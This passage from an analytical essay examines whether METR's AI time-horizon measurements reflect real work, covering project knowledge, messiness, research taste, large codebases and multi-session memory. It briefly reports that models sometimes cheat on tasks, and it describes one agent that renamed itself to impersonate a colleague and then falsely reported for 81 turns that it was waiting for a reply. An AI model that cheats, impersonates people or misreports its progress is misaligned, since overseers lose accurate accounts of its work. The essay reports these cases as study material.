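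A second small comparison supports this. Kwa and colleagues had baseliners attempt six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose listed times assume an engineer who already knows the code. Four tasks listed at under 15 minutes took the baseliners 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, about eight times the 3.9 minutes METR assigns to such tasks. Tasks listed at one to four hours took 132 minutes on average, only 10% more than the assigned 120. The exact ratios are unreliable because the times for engineers who knew the code are estimates, but the ratio was much lower for the longer tasks.

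The table compares different assumptions about the extra time, using a doubling time of four months. The third row is an invented middle case.

| How much longer contractors take | Maintainer time equal to an 8-hour contractor horizon | Wait until the horizon reaches 8 hours of maintainer time |
|---|---|---|
| 18 times as long | 27 minutes | 17 months |
| 5 times as long | 96 minutes | 9 months |
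| 1.5 times as long, plus 80 minutes | 4 hours 27 minutes | 3 months |
| 80 minutes longer | 6 hours 40 minutes | 1 month |

A fixed learning cost would also change the doubling time, as with the times on SWE-bench Verified. If learning the project takes 80 minutes, a time horizon that doubles from 90 to 180 minutes in contractor time grows tenfold in maintainer time, from 10 minutes to 100. Progress measured in maintainer time would be much faster for a while, then settle at the rate on METR's chart.

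For a well-defined job of about a day, the gap is therefore more likely to correspond to a few months than to 17. This reasoning may not hold for a longer project. A newcomer who took over the billing engineer's week of work would learn about the reporting team's field on one day and the client's exception on another, so the time spent learning would keep growing. The first part of issue 9, which took a maintainer 235 minutes, was the METR task most likely to show whether this happens, but Kwa and colleagues give no contractor time for it.

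### The agent's own need for knowledge

Converting between clocks changes only the unit. Missing knowledge can also make the agent fail more often. In METR's formula, if it lowers the agent's logit of success by c, compared with a self-contained task that takes a contractor equally long, the 50% horizon on the project's own work is

horizon in maintainer time = 2^((a − c)/b) / r

In this model, r represents the person's speed and c represents the agent's handicap. The conversion above assumes that c is zero. The results on METR's repository are consistent with that assumption, but four tasks are too few to detect a moderate handicap. With a slope of 0.6, a c of 0.6 would halve the horizon again.

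Giving an agent the missing knowledge should reduce c but does not change r, which is a fact about people. An employer who writes excellent documentation for an agent may lengthen its horizon, but can't assume that the agent will gain as much as a person does from a year on the project.

### Experiments that give agents project knowledge

The simplest way to give an agent knowledge of a project is a context file, often called AGENTS.md, which describes the project and contains standing instructions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files with four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written one. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Files written by a language model lowered it slightly and increased costs by more than 20%. Overviews of the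 code did not help the agents find the relevant files sooner.

The agents did follow the files' instructions. They used the package tool uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. A more likely reason for the small effect is that the task descriptions already included most of what the agents needed. Many of the original descriptions were too vague to test, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model rewrite them with precise specifications. This made the scoring fair, but it also supplied some of the context that a real worker would have had to know.

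*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no clear benefit either. In 288 runs on 17 tasks from three repositories, Claude Code passed 53% of the time without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex passed 59% without and 57% with. Khatri examined several near misses and attributed them to programming mistakes, not to missing facts about the project. With a sample this small, the study would miss a real effect of 30 percentage points almost half the time.

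Claude Code did finish about 24% sooner with one file. The file included a warning that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code ran the suite less often. A maintainer's experience saves time in the same way, though the 24% comes from only five tasks and may be chance.

Context files mostly contain what developers think to write down. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, studied knowledge that nobody had written down. In one task, an agent had to write a function that sets up a search engine. The agent's code ran without errors but failed every test, partly because the function didn't register its link to the language model with a shared component, where other parts of the program would look for it. No document stated this rule, and the agent never looked for one.

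On a benchmark of such tasks, an agent solved 19.1%. Giving it the source code of everything the solution depended on raised this by a fifth, to about 23%. Having it explore the repository and summarize what it learned added only 4.8% in relative terms. Jiang and colleagues then had an agent practice by rewriting existing functions whose bodies they had deleted, and compared the outputs with those of the originals. The agent recorded lessons from its mistakes, and the system showed it each lesson when it later worked on the related code. This method solved 16.7% more tasks, in relative terms, than the best competing method.

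An agent can learn an unwritten rule from this kind of practice only if the existing code already follows it. It would not learn, for example, that a sales team still needs some old records.

Agents also miss such connections in company code. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 tasks from mature business repositories. Parts that the agents left unfinished or did not connect to the rest of the system accounted for 72% of the lost credit. The agents often never opened a file they needed, but this does not prove that missing knowledge caused the failures.

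The largest gains come from "skills", which are files that explain how to do a certain kind of job. On the benchmark *SkillsBench* (2026), a skill raised success on a financial reporting task from 0% to 68.5%. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, skills written by people raised the benchmark's average from 24.3% to 40.6%, while skills that the models wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. Much of what skills contain is trade knowledge that a good contractor would already have. Skills can also mislead agents, and *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) notes that they made results worse on 16 of the 84 SkillsBench tasks. In its own test on 15 cybersecurity challenges, agents succeeded in 38 of 45 attempts with a set of templates and 35 of 45 without.

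METR's formula can put these results on a common scale. The last column assumes a slope of 0.6, which may not hold on these benchmarks.

| Knowledge supplied | Success without it | Success with it | Equivalent change in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context file, Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 0.9 times |
| Context file, Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 1.1 times |
| Source code of all dependencies | 19.1% | 22.9% | 1.3 times |
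| Skills written by people | 24.3% | 40.6% | 2.4 times |

At a doubling time of four months, even the gain from skills equals only about five months of progress. Written knowledge seems to help most when it is specific to the job and hard for the agent to work out itself. None of these experiments gave the same knowledge to a series of models released over several years, so they can't show whether newer models benefit more or whether the doubling time on high-context work differs from METR's.

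### Can a task be separated from the rest of the job?

All of these experiments start with a task that someone has already separated from other work. Epoch AI's essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* argues that separating the task is often the difficult part. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and language models write them well, yet people still write their own. To answer an email about a possible job, an agent would have to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. To follow up on a conversation, it would have to know what the two people said.

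A calendar is easy to share, but sharing everything else might mean recording people's conversations at work, which would create privacy problems. The essay also rejects the idea that an AI able to do every one-second task could do every job. Splitting a job into tiny pieces makes each piece depend on the others and makes it hard to tell which one caused a failure.

One reply is that an agent can learn a project faster than a new employee. It can read years of messages, code changes and meeting notes in the time a person takes to read a few pages. Epoch AI accepts that models find information quickly in very long texts. If METR's contractors lost the 80 minutes mostly to reading, an agent with access to good records might lose very little time.

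An agent can look up project knowledge that someone has recorded. Searching helps less with unrecorded knowledge, as the small gain from repository summaries in Jiang and colleagues' study suggests, and an agent won't search for a rule it doesn't know exists. A new employee has the same problem, but colleagues notice the mistake and explain the rule. An agent could learn this way too if people corrected it and it kept the lesson for later sessions.

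For now, people who use agents often supply the project knowledge themselves. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a study by Kumar and colleagues in which some developers gave an agent their whole task and others split it into parts first. The developers told the agent what they knew about the repository, but the main obstacle to using it well was the unwritten knowledge it still lacked. When a developer splits the work, the agent's time horizon applies to each part, and the developer still has to choose the parts and explain what the agent needs to know.

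## Do agents do worse on messier tasks, and is the gap closing?

Missing context is only one reason real work is harder than a test. Goals can be vague, mistakes can be permanent, and other people can change the situation during the work. Kwa and colleagues call such features messiness. When they read failed attempts, they noticed that agents had trouble on tasks with no clear way to check a solution. In two of the hardest tasks for their length, the agent had to guess a hidden function, and information about the function was difficult to gather.

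To find out whether the pattern was general, they scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for messiness and compared the scores with the agents' results.

### The 16 messiness factors

Two contractors and one researcher recorded which of 16 factors each task has. A task's messiness score is the number of factors it has.

| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| Goals and scoring | Scoring is not fully automatic; the instructions leave out scoring details that affect what to do; a useful result has to meet unstated requirements; the task provides no way to check an answer |
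| Costly mistakes | A limited resource can run out; the agent can't easily return to the starting state; an early mistake may permanently lower the best possible score |
| Changing surroundings | The environment changes even if the agent does nothing; opponents exploit weaknesses; the task needs real-time coordination; it is hard to tell which effects the agent caused |
| Realism and novelty | The task reflects a real problem that nobody has simplified; the agent has to find information it could not know beforehand; an unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty |
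| Changes to the agent itself | The agent has to modify itself or build itself a tool; the agent has to improve its own general ability |

Some definitions are fairly exact. The factor for early mistakes applies if a weak but qualified person would have more than a 20% chance of doing permanent damage in the first half of the task. Other definitions leave more to the labeller's judgment. For one factor, the labeller has to decide whether an agent could realistically meet the stated target with a useless result. For example, an agent asked to train a small, accurate language model might produce one that takes a minute to write each word.

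The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the paper. By the same definitions, the billing engineer's week would score at least 8. It is a real job, other teams change their plans during it, a mistake can reach customers, and a colleague judges the result partly by unwritten rules.

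### How much does messiness lower success?

Messier tasks tend to take people longer, so a simple comparison of success rates would mix the effects of messiness and length. Kwa and colleagues therefore predicted the success rate on each task from how long it takes people, then subtracted the prediction from the actual rate. If they predicted a 60% success rate and agents achieved 45%, the difference was −15 percentage points. They then fitted a straight line relating these differences to the messiness scores.

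Each point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8.1 percentage points. Messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation that human completion time left unexplained.

The effect of messiness on success rate can't be linear across the whole scale. At 8.1 percentage points per point of messiness, going from the average score of 3.2 to a score of 12 would lower the success rate by 71 percentage points, which is impossible for an agent that succeeds half the time. Measuring the effect in logits avoids this problem. Near a 50% success rate, 8.1 percentage points is about 0.32 logits. With a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling of task length, each point of messiness then shortens the 50% horizon by about 30%.

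If that rate held all the way up the messiness scale, the horizon for writing research papers would be roughly 9 to 80 times shorter than for METR's average task. At a doubling time of four months, it would be one to two years behind. This is a guess about tasks much messier than any in the suite, and it gives every factor the same weight. METR had no tasks that involved another autonomous agent and very few where a single mistake had serious consequences, so we can't tell from the data how much those features matter.

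The size of the effect is also uncertain within the suite. Kwa and colleagues chose factors they expected to make tasks harder for the models of the time, which may have exaggerated the effect. They warn that an adjustment for messiness may work less well for much older or newer models. Several factors tend to occur together. For example, if an agent can't easily restart a task, an early mistake is also likely to hurt the result. About a hundred tasks are too few to separate the effects of 16 overlapping factors.

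In one small experiment, researchers changed a task that requires finding a fact in a collection of documents. They gave the files and folders meaningless names and stopped telling the solver which report to look in. People's time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%, the opposite of what the researchers expected. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. When it wasn't given the report's name, it searched more widely. The increase could be partly due to chance, since there were only about a hundred attempts in total, but the case shows that a change can slow people down without making a task harder for an agent.

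A later analysis of METR's data, *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, tested popular theories about which task properties explain why models are so much better at some tasks than at others, and found little or no support for any of them. It also used yes-or-no labels, and its author suspects that graded ones might have revealed more. Another possible problem is that METR scores a run as zero if the model cheated, even if the model could have solved the task honestly.

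### Did agents improve as fast on messier tasks?

Kwa and colleagues compared trends by dividing the tasks into a less messy and a messier group, and each group into tasks shorter and longer than an hour. On the shorter tasks, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both messiness groups. They found no sign that progress was slower or had plateaued on the messier tasks, whether short or long.

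A fixed penalty for messiness would produce this pattern, where success rates are lower on messier tasks but follow a similar trend. But equal gains in percentage points don't show that the penalty was fixed, because the same gain in points can correspond to different gains in logits. In each of these invented cases, both groups gain 40 points and stay 20 points apart.

| Less messy tasks | Messier tasks | Gap at the start (logits) | Gap at the end (logits) |
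|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 70% | 10% to 50% | 1.35 | 0.85 |
| 40% to 80% | 20% to 60% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 50% to 90% | 30% to 70% | 0.85 | 1.35 |

The gap shrinks in the first case, stays the same in the second and grows in the third. Equal 40-point gains are therefore good evidence against a plateau on messier tasks, but weak evidence that the doubling times are the same.

### How a narrow range can hide a growing gap

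The messiest tasks in METR's suite are only about as messy as an ordinary week at work. If messiness slows progress slightly, the effect could be too small to detect in METR's data but still large for a research project.

Suppose the slope is 0.7 and ability on tasks of average messiness rises by 2.1 logits a year, so the horizon doubles every four months. Suppose also that each extra point of messiness slows the rise by 0.1 logits a year. If the two groups of tasks differ by three points on average, the gap between them grows by 0.3 logits a year, or 0.7 logits over the 28 months that Kwa and colleagues studied.

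With 50 independent tasks in each group, the change in the gap between the groups from an early model to a late one has a standard error of nearly 0.6 logits, so a change of 0.7 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Some of METR's tasks are related, which makes the comparison less precise. Using the same tasks for every model and including models from between the two dates would make it more precise.

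On a research project with a messiness score of 12, which is 8.8 points above the suite's average, ability would rise by only 2.1 − 0.88 = 1.22 logits a year, and the horizon would double about every seven months. Over two years, the horizon would grow 11-fold on the research project, compared with 64-fold on METR's average task.

These numbers are invented, and the true interaction could be zero or even favour messy tasks. METR could learn more from a few tasks with very high messiness scores than from many more with scores of 2 or 3. These tasks are hard to build because several of the factors conflict with automatic scoring, and paying people to judge every attempt would be expensive.

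### METR's judgement tasks

Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks of this kind in METR's capability update of 20 November 2026. Two of them test judgement that AI researchers need, and Newsroom America summarizes the results:

- Models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The staff did not consider a single one useful.
- Models scored philosophical arguments, and did worse at it than people.

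The second task is probably based on Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that METR (2026) used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5.

Models have improved at designing evaluations, although none of their designs were useful. According to Newsroom America, METR describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These findings are probably consistent, because a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would want to use.

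Neither task gives a time horizon, because the results are ratings with no human time attached. METR therefore can't place them on its chart or calculate a doubling time from them. A count of zero useful designs is also a poor measure of progress. If the share of useful designs rose from 0.1% to 5%, that would be a gain of about 4 logits, more than two years' progress at the recent rate on METR's software tasks. But a test of 20 designs would still have a 36% chance of finding no useful ones.

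In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about how to measure success and which information mattered most. METR judged it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

By the autumn, METR was limiting some of its conclusions to work with clear and fast feedback. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", relying mainly on a version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In that contest, an agent can make a change, train the model and soon see whether the change helped. But a researcher who chooses a new line of work may wait months for a result and still not know whether another choice would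 have been better. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely.

### Does training on checkable tasks help with other work?

Researchers disagree about whether progress on checkable tasks will carry over to messier work. The case for a growing gap is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the attempts. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives documentation quality as an example of something a program can't easily score. METR therefore thought AI systems might do better on tasks that a program can evaluate, in which case benchmarks would overstate their usefulness. If developers keep putting most of their effort into training on those tasks, the gap should grow with each new model.

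*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common version of this argument about "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Even peer reviewers often can't tell how important an idea will be, so it can be scored accurately only years later. On this view, developers can't get around this by using language models as judges, collecting human preferences or simulating the research world. Some researchers conclude that an AI able to do a research intern's job is further away than benchmarks suggest.

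Epoch AI's study of whether progress has sped up somewhat supports this argument. On the three measures where progress accelerated, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. But developers began using more reinforcement learning at about the same time as they gave models more computing power for each answer, so the study can't show which change was responsible.

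The opposing argument is that hard-to-check work uses many of the same abilities as checkable work. A research project with a vague goal still involves reading carefully, writing code, finding mistakes and changing a plan that has failed, and an agent can practise all of these on checkable tasks. When Kwa and colleagues classified failed runs, they found that repeating an action that had already failed caused 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1. An agent that recovers from its mistakes should do better at almost any long job.

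In the same sample, half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, often by submitting an answer without checking it, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. Part of the increase may be because o1 was failing at harder tasks. Still, learning to respond to error messages doesn't necessarily teach an agent to recognize unfinished work when there is no error message.

Both sides can be partly right, because agents can get much better at hard-to-check work even as the gap between it and checkable work grows. Suppose two-thirds of each year's gain in ability on checkable tasks carries over to hard-to-check work. Assuming the same slope for both, if the horizon on checkable tasks doubles every four months, the horizon on hard-to-check work doubles every six. So the improvement in designing evaluations shows that progress on hard-to-check work hasn't stopped, but it can't show whether the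 gap is closing.

Mertens and colleagues found slower improvement in logits on labour-market tasks judged by people. This is consistent with a growing gap, but it is not a clean test because those tasks differed from METR's in much more than how they were scored.

### Evidence from OpenAI and Google

AI developers have better data on this than anyone else because their staff give agents real research work every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's agents speed up research and where they remain weak. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. An agent with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks. At the same slope, a 46% success rate would imply a horizon of about two and a half hours, one-sixteenth as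 long.

Messiness may not be the main reason for the gap. If OpenAI states the length of its tasks in the time its own researchers would need, the tasks would take METR's contractors longer than stated, because the researchers already know the projects. This could explain a small part of the gap or nearly all of it, depending on whether knowing the project saves a fixed amount of time or a fixed proportion.

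Success rates for different kinds of work don't closely follow how easy the work is to check either. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Inference code is relatively easy to check, because a program can test its output and measure its speed. The tasks probably differed in other ways, including length, but ease of checking alone would not have predicted such a poor result.

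Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is large and growing. He estimates that the 80% horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. He also finds that the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend. If he is right about the growth rates, the doubling time on real research is longer than METR's.

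His benchmark horizons are estimates extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, not METR measurements. Using an 80% success rate also makes the comparison sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, a problem Naam's critics have raised. If 15% of the internal tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, that alone would make its 80% horizon five times shorter.

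A constant share of impossible tasks would shorten the internal horizon without slowing its growth, as long as the share stays below 20%. But the tasks may have changed between June and October. Employees who trust a new agent more will probably give it harder and vaguer tasks, so its success rate could stay level while its ability rises. OpenAI could test this by giving its June and October agents the same tasks.

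## Do agents do worse in large codebases and on work that spans many sessions?

The billing engineer works in a codebase that other people have extended for years, and on Friday she still needs what she learned on Monday. In the munge_data task, by contrast, the solver works with a handful of files and has no earlier work to remember.

Agents score badly on benchmarks built from large or long software projects. Those projects also take people longer, and METR's formula already predicts more failures on longer tasks. The low scores suggest that time horizons overstate what agents can do only if agents do worse on these projects than on other tasks that take people the same time.

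### Four kinds of size

A software task can be large in several ways:

- The repository, which is the project's whole collection of files, may hold a lot of code.
- The engineer may have to understand a lot of that code to make the change safely.
- She may have to edit many files.
- She may have to remember a lot from earlier work, such as the exception that a client agreed to by phone.

A task can be large in one of these ways and small in the others. In *SWE-bench* (2023), the larger collection from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn, the median task comes from a codebase of almost 1,900 files and 400,000 lines, but a typical solution changes only about two files. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) built a harder successor by leaving out edits of ten lines or fewer. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected major new features for very large systems. It also measured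 several other benchmarks with larger programming jobs than SWE-bench, including DeepSWE and FeatureBench. The table gives averages per task.

| Benchmark | Lines in the repository | Lines changed | Files changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 254,000 | 38 | 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 270,000 | 300 | 7.2 |
| DeepSWE | 67,000 | 1,670 | 11.6 |
| FeatureBench | 491,000 | 2,050 | 15.4 |
| LoLBench | 2,394,000 | 5,499 | 64.9 |

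DeepSWE's repositories are about a quarter the size of those in SWE-bench Verified, but its solutions change more than forty times as many lines. So if an agent scores lower on DeepSWE, the size of the codebase isn't the reason.

The amount of code that matters to a task is harder to measure, because an engineer may need to read files that she doesn't edit. Code reviews give a rough indication. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) examined review comments on agent-written changes. The odds that a comment named something outside the change rose by a factor of 1.35 (95% interval: 1.15 to 1.59) for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the repository. The relevant code therefore seems to grow with the repository, but far more slowly. Among repositories of 1,500 files or more, the estimate was too imprecise to show whether the rise continues.

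A task can also depend on many parts of a small codebase. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) asked agents to reason about code in repositories, one of which had only 1,200 lines. Agents did steadily worse as the scope of the questions widened from a single file to the whole repository.

### How an agent handles more text than it can read at once

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. Current windows often hold between 200,000 and a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a line of code takes about ten tokens, a codebase of 400,000 lines takes about four million, so an agent can't read it all at once. Instead, it searches for likely file names or phrases and reads what it finds. This method, called retrieval, fails when the agent doesn't know what to search for.

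The record of the agent's own work also fills the context window. When the record gets too long, many scaffolds replace the earlier part with a model-written summary, which may leave out a detail that matters later.

None of this carries information into the next session, which starts blank unless the scaffold has saved something. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn in *The Horizon Gap* that researchers often confuse a long context window with long-term memory. A model with a million-token window may still retain nothing from an earlier session.

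Benchmarks usually test agents without long-term memory. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of coding agents and found five, including the widely used SWE-agent and OpenHands, that treat every task as independent. Agents designed for everyday use more often save notes or whole sessions. Benchmark scores may therefore understate how well these agents handle projects that last weeks.

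### Codebase size and the number of files changed

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) analyzed 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories. A single model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, had attempted each task about five times on average. The paper predicted the model's success from 54 properties of the correct solution, the repository and the instructions. Given one success and one failure, the prediction ranked the success higher about 86% of the time. The best predictors were how scattered the correct solution's edits were and how large the repository was.

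This is good evidence that size and difficulty are correlated, but the data don't include how long the tasks took people. Scattered edits in a large repository probably take people longer too, so the model may have done no worse than expected for tasks of that length.

SWE-bench Pro has the same problem. Deng and colleagues found that success dropped sharply as solutions involved more files, but they did not compare tasks of equal length. They estimated that the tasks could take a professional hours to days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still solved more than 10% of the problems that required changes to ten or more files, while the open-source models solved almost none. The groups with the largest changes contained only 20 to 30 problems each.

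They also bought private code from startups and made 276 problems from it. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public problems but only 15.7% of the private ones. If both sets took people equally long, that gap of 1.35 logits would mean the horizon on private code is about a fifth as long, assuming a slope of 0.6. But the private problems may be longer, and models may have seen some of the public repositories in training, though the researchers chose repositories whose licenses make this less likely.

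The steepest drop is in *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), in which agents translate whole codebases. They passed an average of 91.3% of the tests on codebases of fewer than 10,000 lines, but only 15.3% on those of more than 50,000. The paper attributes the drop to the difficulty of keeping a coherent understanding of thousands of connected files.

A simpler explanation is that a larger codebase takes longer to translate. The drop is about 4.1 logits. METR's curve, with a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling of task length, predicts the same drop when a task becomes about 110 times as long. Translating 110,000 lines could easily take a person 110 times as long as translating 1,000. The comparison is rough because the scores count individual tests instead of complete tasks, but it shows that task length alone could explain the drop, without agents having any special trouble with large codebases.

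### Finding the right code

Peng and colleagues came closer to isolating one of the difficulties, finding the relevant code. Each of LoLBench's 100 tasks gives the agent a proposal of about 5,000 words, written by the project's own community. The proposal describes a new feature and its general design but rarely specifies which parts of the code to change. The best two of 28 combinations of model and scaffold, both with Claude Opus 5, completed 14% of the tasks. Agents often failed because they found only some of the code that needed changing.

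The researchers then gave three agents a list of the files in the real solution and a description of the interfaces between its parts. Their success rates rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, but none exceeded 34%. An increase from 14% to 34% is about 1.15 logits, equivalent to a horizon almost four times as long. Finding the right code is therefore a large part of the difficulty.

This comparison uses the same tasks but doesn't hold human time constant either, because a person would also work faster with the list.

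A better test would put the same task in a small and a large version of a repository, with the extra code unrelated to the task. None of the studies above did this. Human time would hardly change, so any drop in agents' success would suggest that time horizons don't generalize to larger codebases. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) used a similar design to study code quality, giving agents the same 33 tasks in cleaner and messier versions of six repositories. Pass rates differed by only 0.9 percentage points, although the number of times agents went back to a file differed by about a third.

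Size may not be the most important difference between repositories. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, measured how long agents' proposed changes waited before someone accepted or closed them. After adjustment for the change, the agent, and repository features such as size and age, 39% of the remaining variation in waiting time was between repositories. The variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents' changes as for people's. Waiting time depends on the habits of a project's maintainers as well as the quality of the work, so it is not a measure of ability. But the repository is clearly a source of variation in its own right, and an average over many repositories may be a poor guide to one company's code.

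### The HORIZON benchmark

Large projects also involve more steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in a controlled way. It defines a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions.

Researchers lengthened some tasks by inserting steps that no agent could skip, such as checking permissions before changing a file, and others by combining several short tasks into one. They tested GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot, and plotted detailed curves for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

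Success generally declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. On website tasks the drop came after very few extensions, and on operating system and database tasks it came later. On the robot tasks, success fell steeply from the start.

If an agent had the same chance of error at every step, its success rate would fall fastest at the beginning. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 10 steps without error 60% of the time, 20 steps 36% of the time, and 40 steps 13% of the time. In HORIZON, success declines slowly and then drops sharply, which suggests that later steps are harder, perhaps because earlier mistakes affect them or because the agent no longer follows an early instruction. But some extensions add more actions than others, so the spacing of the tasks may also explain part of the drop.

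HORIZON shows that these agents fail more often as tasks get longer. METR's curve predicts this too, since a person would also take longer on the extended tasks. Wang and colleagues don't report human times, so HORIZON can't show whether the agents fail sooner than those times would suggest.

### Why steps are not the same as human time

The time a task takes a person depends mostly on how much thinking and checking it requires, while the number of steps depends on the tools. An engineer can spend a day looking for a bug that she fixes by changing one line. She can rename 500 files in a minute with a single command, though doing it by hand would take 500 actions.

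The number of steps an agent takes is an even worse measure of difficulty. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and took 98 actions, while a person could have sent the message in one minute.

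A mistake does more damage when later steps depend on it. Suppose two jobs each take a person a day. One is forty unrelated corrections to a document, and the other is forty changes to a program, each of which relies on the one before. An agent that gets the third correction wrong can still get the remaining 37 right. A mistake in the third change to the program may ruin all the later changes, unless the agent notices and fixes it.

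The same study suggests that agents often don't notice their errors. In 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents, the original error typically appeared less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the agents later encountered evidence that contradicted the error, but they acted on it in only about one in eight of those cases. The sample includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents recover.

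If real projects contain more dependent steps per hour than METR's tasks, horizons on those projects will be shorter. Researchers could test this by timing people on tasks that take equally long but differ in how many steps depend on earlier ones.

### Building on an agent's own earlier work

METR's tasks end when the agent submits an answer. In many jobs, the worker stays responsible for the result and has to return to it when something changes. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls this "work persistence".

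Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, tested part of it with 100 chains of real bugs. Most chains have three bugs from the same project, in the order in which they occurred, and their fixes involve some of the same code. Seven models attempted each chain under three conditions:

- Before each bug, the researchers installed the correct fixes for all earlier bugs.
- The agent worked on top of its own earlier fixes, right or wrong, but started each bug with no record of the previous sessions.
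- The agent worked on top of its own fixes and kept the full record.

The models solved 58.9% of the bugs on average when the earlier fixes were correct, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own fixes. Keeping the record raised the second figure only to 36.9%. The later bugs were not inherently harder. GPT-5.5 solved 61% of first bugs and 76% of third bugs when the earlier fixes were correct, but only 28% of third bugs when it had to build on its own fixes.

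Incomplete fixes caused most of this damage. In one chain, the correct fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. Its next fix was correct, but a test still failed because of the changes missing from the earlier one. This also explains why the record rarely helped, since the code was still incomplete even if the agent remembered its earlier fix.

Agents solved fewer bugs when they built on their own fixes than when they built on correct ones, and summaries made the drop larger. The relative drop was 33% for agents that kept the full text of their current record and 40% for agents whose scaffold summarized long records.

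The bug reports are the same in every condition, so this is a much better comparison than one between small and large repositories. But the time a person would need still varies slightly. Someone who inherited the agent's incomplete fix would have to finish it before the next fix could work, which would take longer than starting from correct code.

The effect on a time horizon also depends on what counts as the task. If each bug is a separate task, the gap on third bugs is about 2 logits, which would make the horizon roughly ten times shorter. If the whole chain is one task, as it would be under METR's method, the agent must solve every bug to succeed. Average success on whole chains fell from 20% with correct earlier fixes to 17% without them, a drop of 0.2 logits, which would make the horizon about 1.3 times shorter.

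The two results differ so much because most of the damage affects bugs that come after a failure. METR would already have counted the chain as failed, so later failures don't change the score. But a company has to keep using its codebase after a bad fix, so the later failures would harm it too. A reviewer who caught the incomplete fix would prevent much of that harm.

*SWE-Chain* (2026) tested agents on longer maintenance work, in which they upgrade a software package through a series of releases. Nine combinations of model and scaffold completed 44.8% of the required changes on average. That figure alone doesn't measure how much the difficulty increased from agents having to build on their own earlier upgrades.

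### What notes and memory tools recover

In ChainSWE, a bug report and the code usually contain enough information to fix the bug. Other work depends on a fact that the agent can get only from an earlier session. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested a very simple case, a small codebase with two interchangeable login modules. The team had decided to use only one, but the code didn't show which. Agents chose the wrong module in all five runs when they had no record of the decision, and the right one every time when they had it. The results were the same for a leading model and for Haiku, a smaller one.

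*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) uses harder cases. For instance, a reviewer in an early session might tell the agent to include an exact code word in all future export functions. In a later session, the agent has to write an export function and passes only if the function includes the code word. Other tasks test whether the agent ignores a rule that no longer applies.

| Memory | Successes in 180 attempts |
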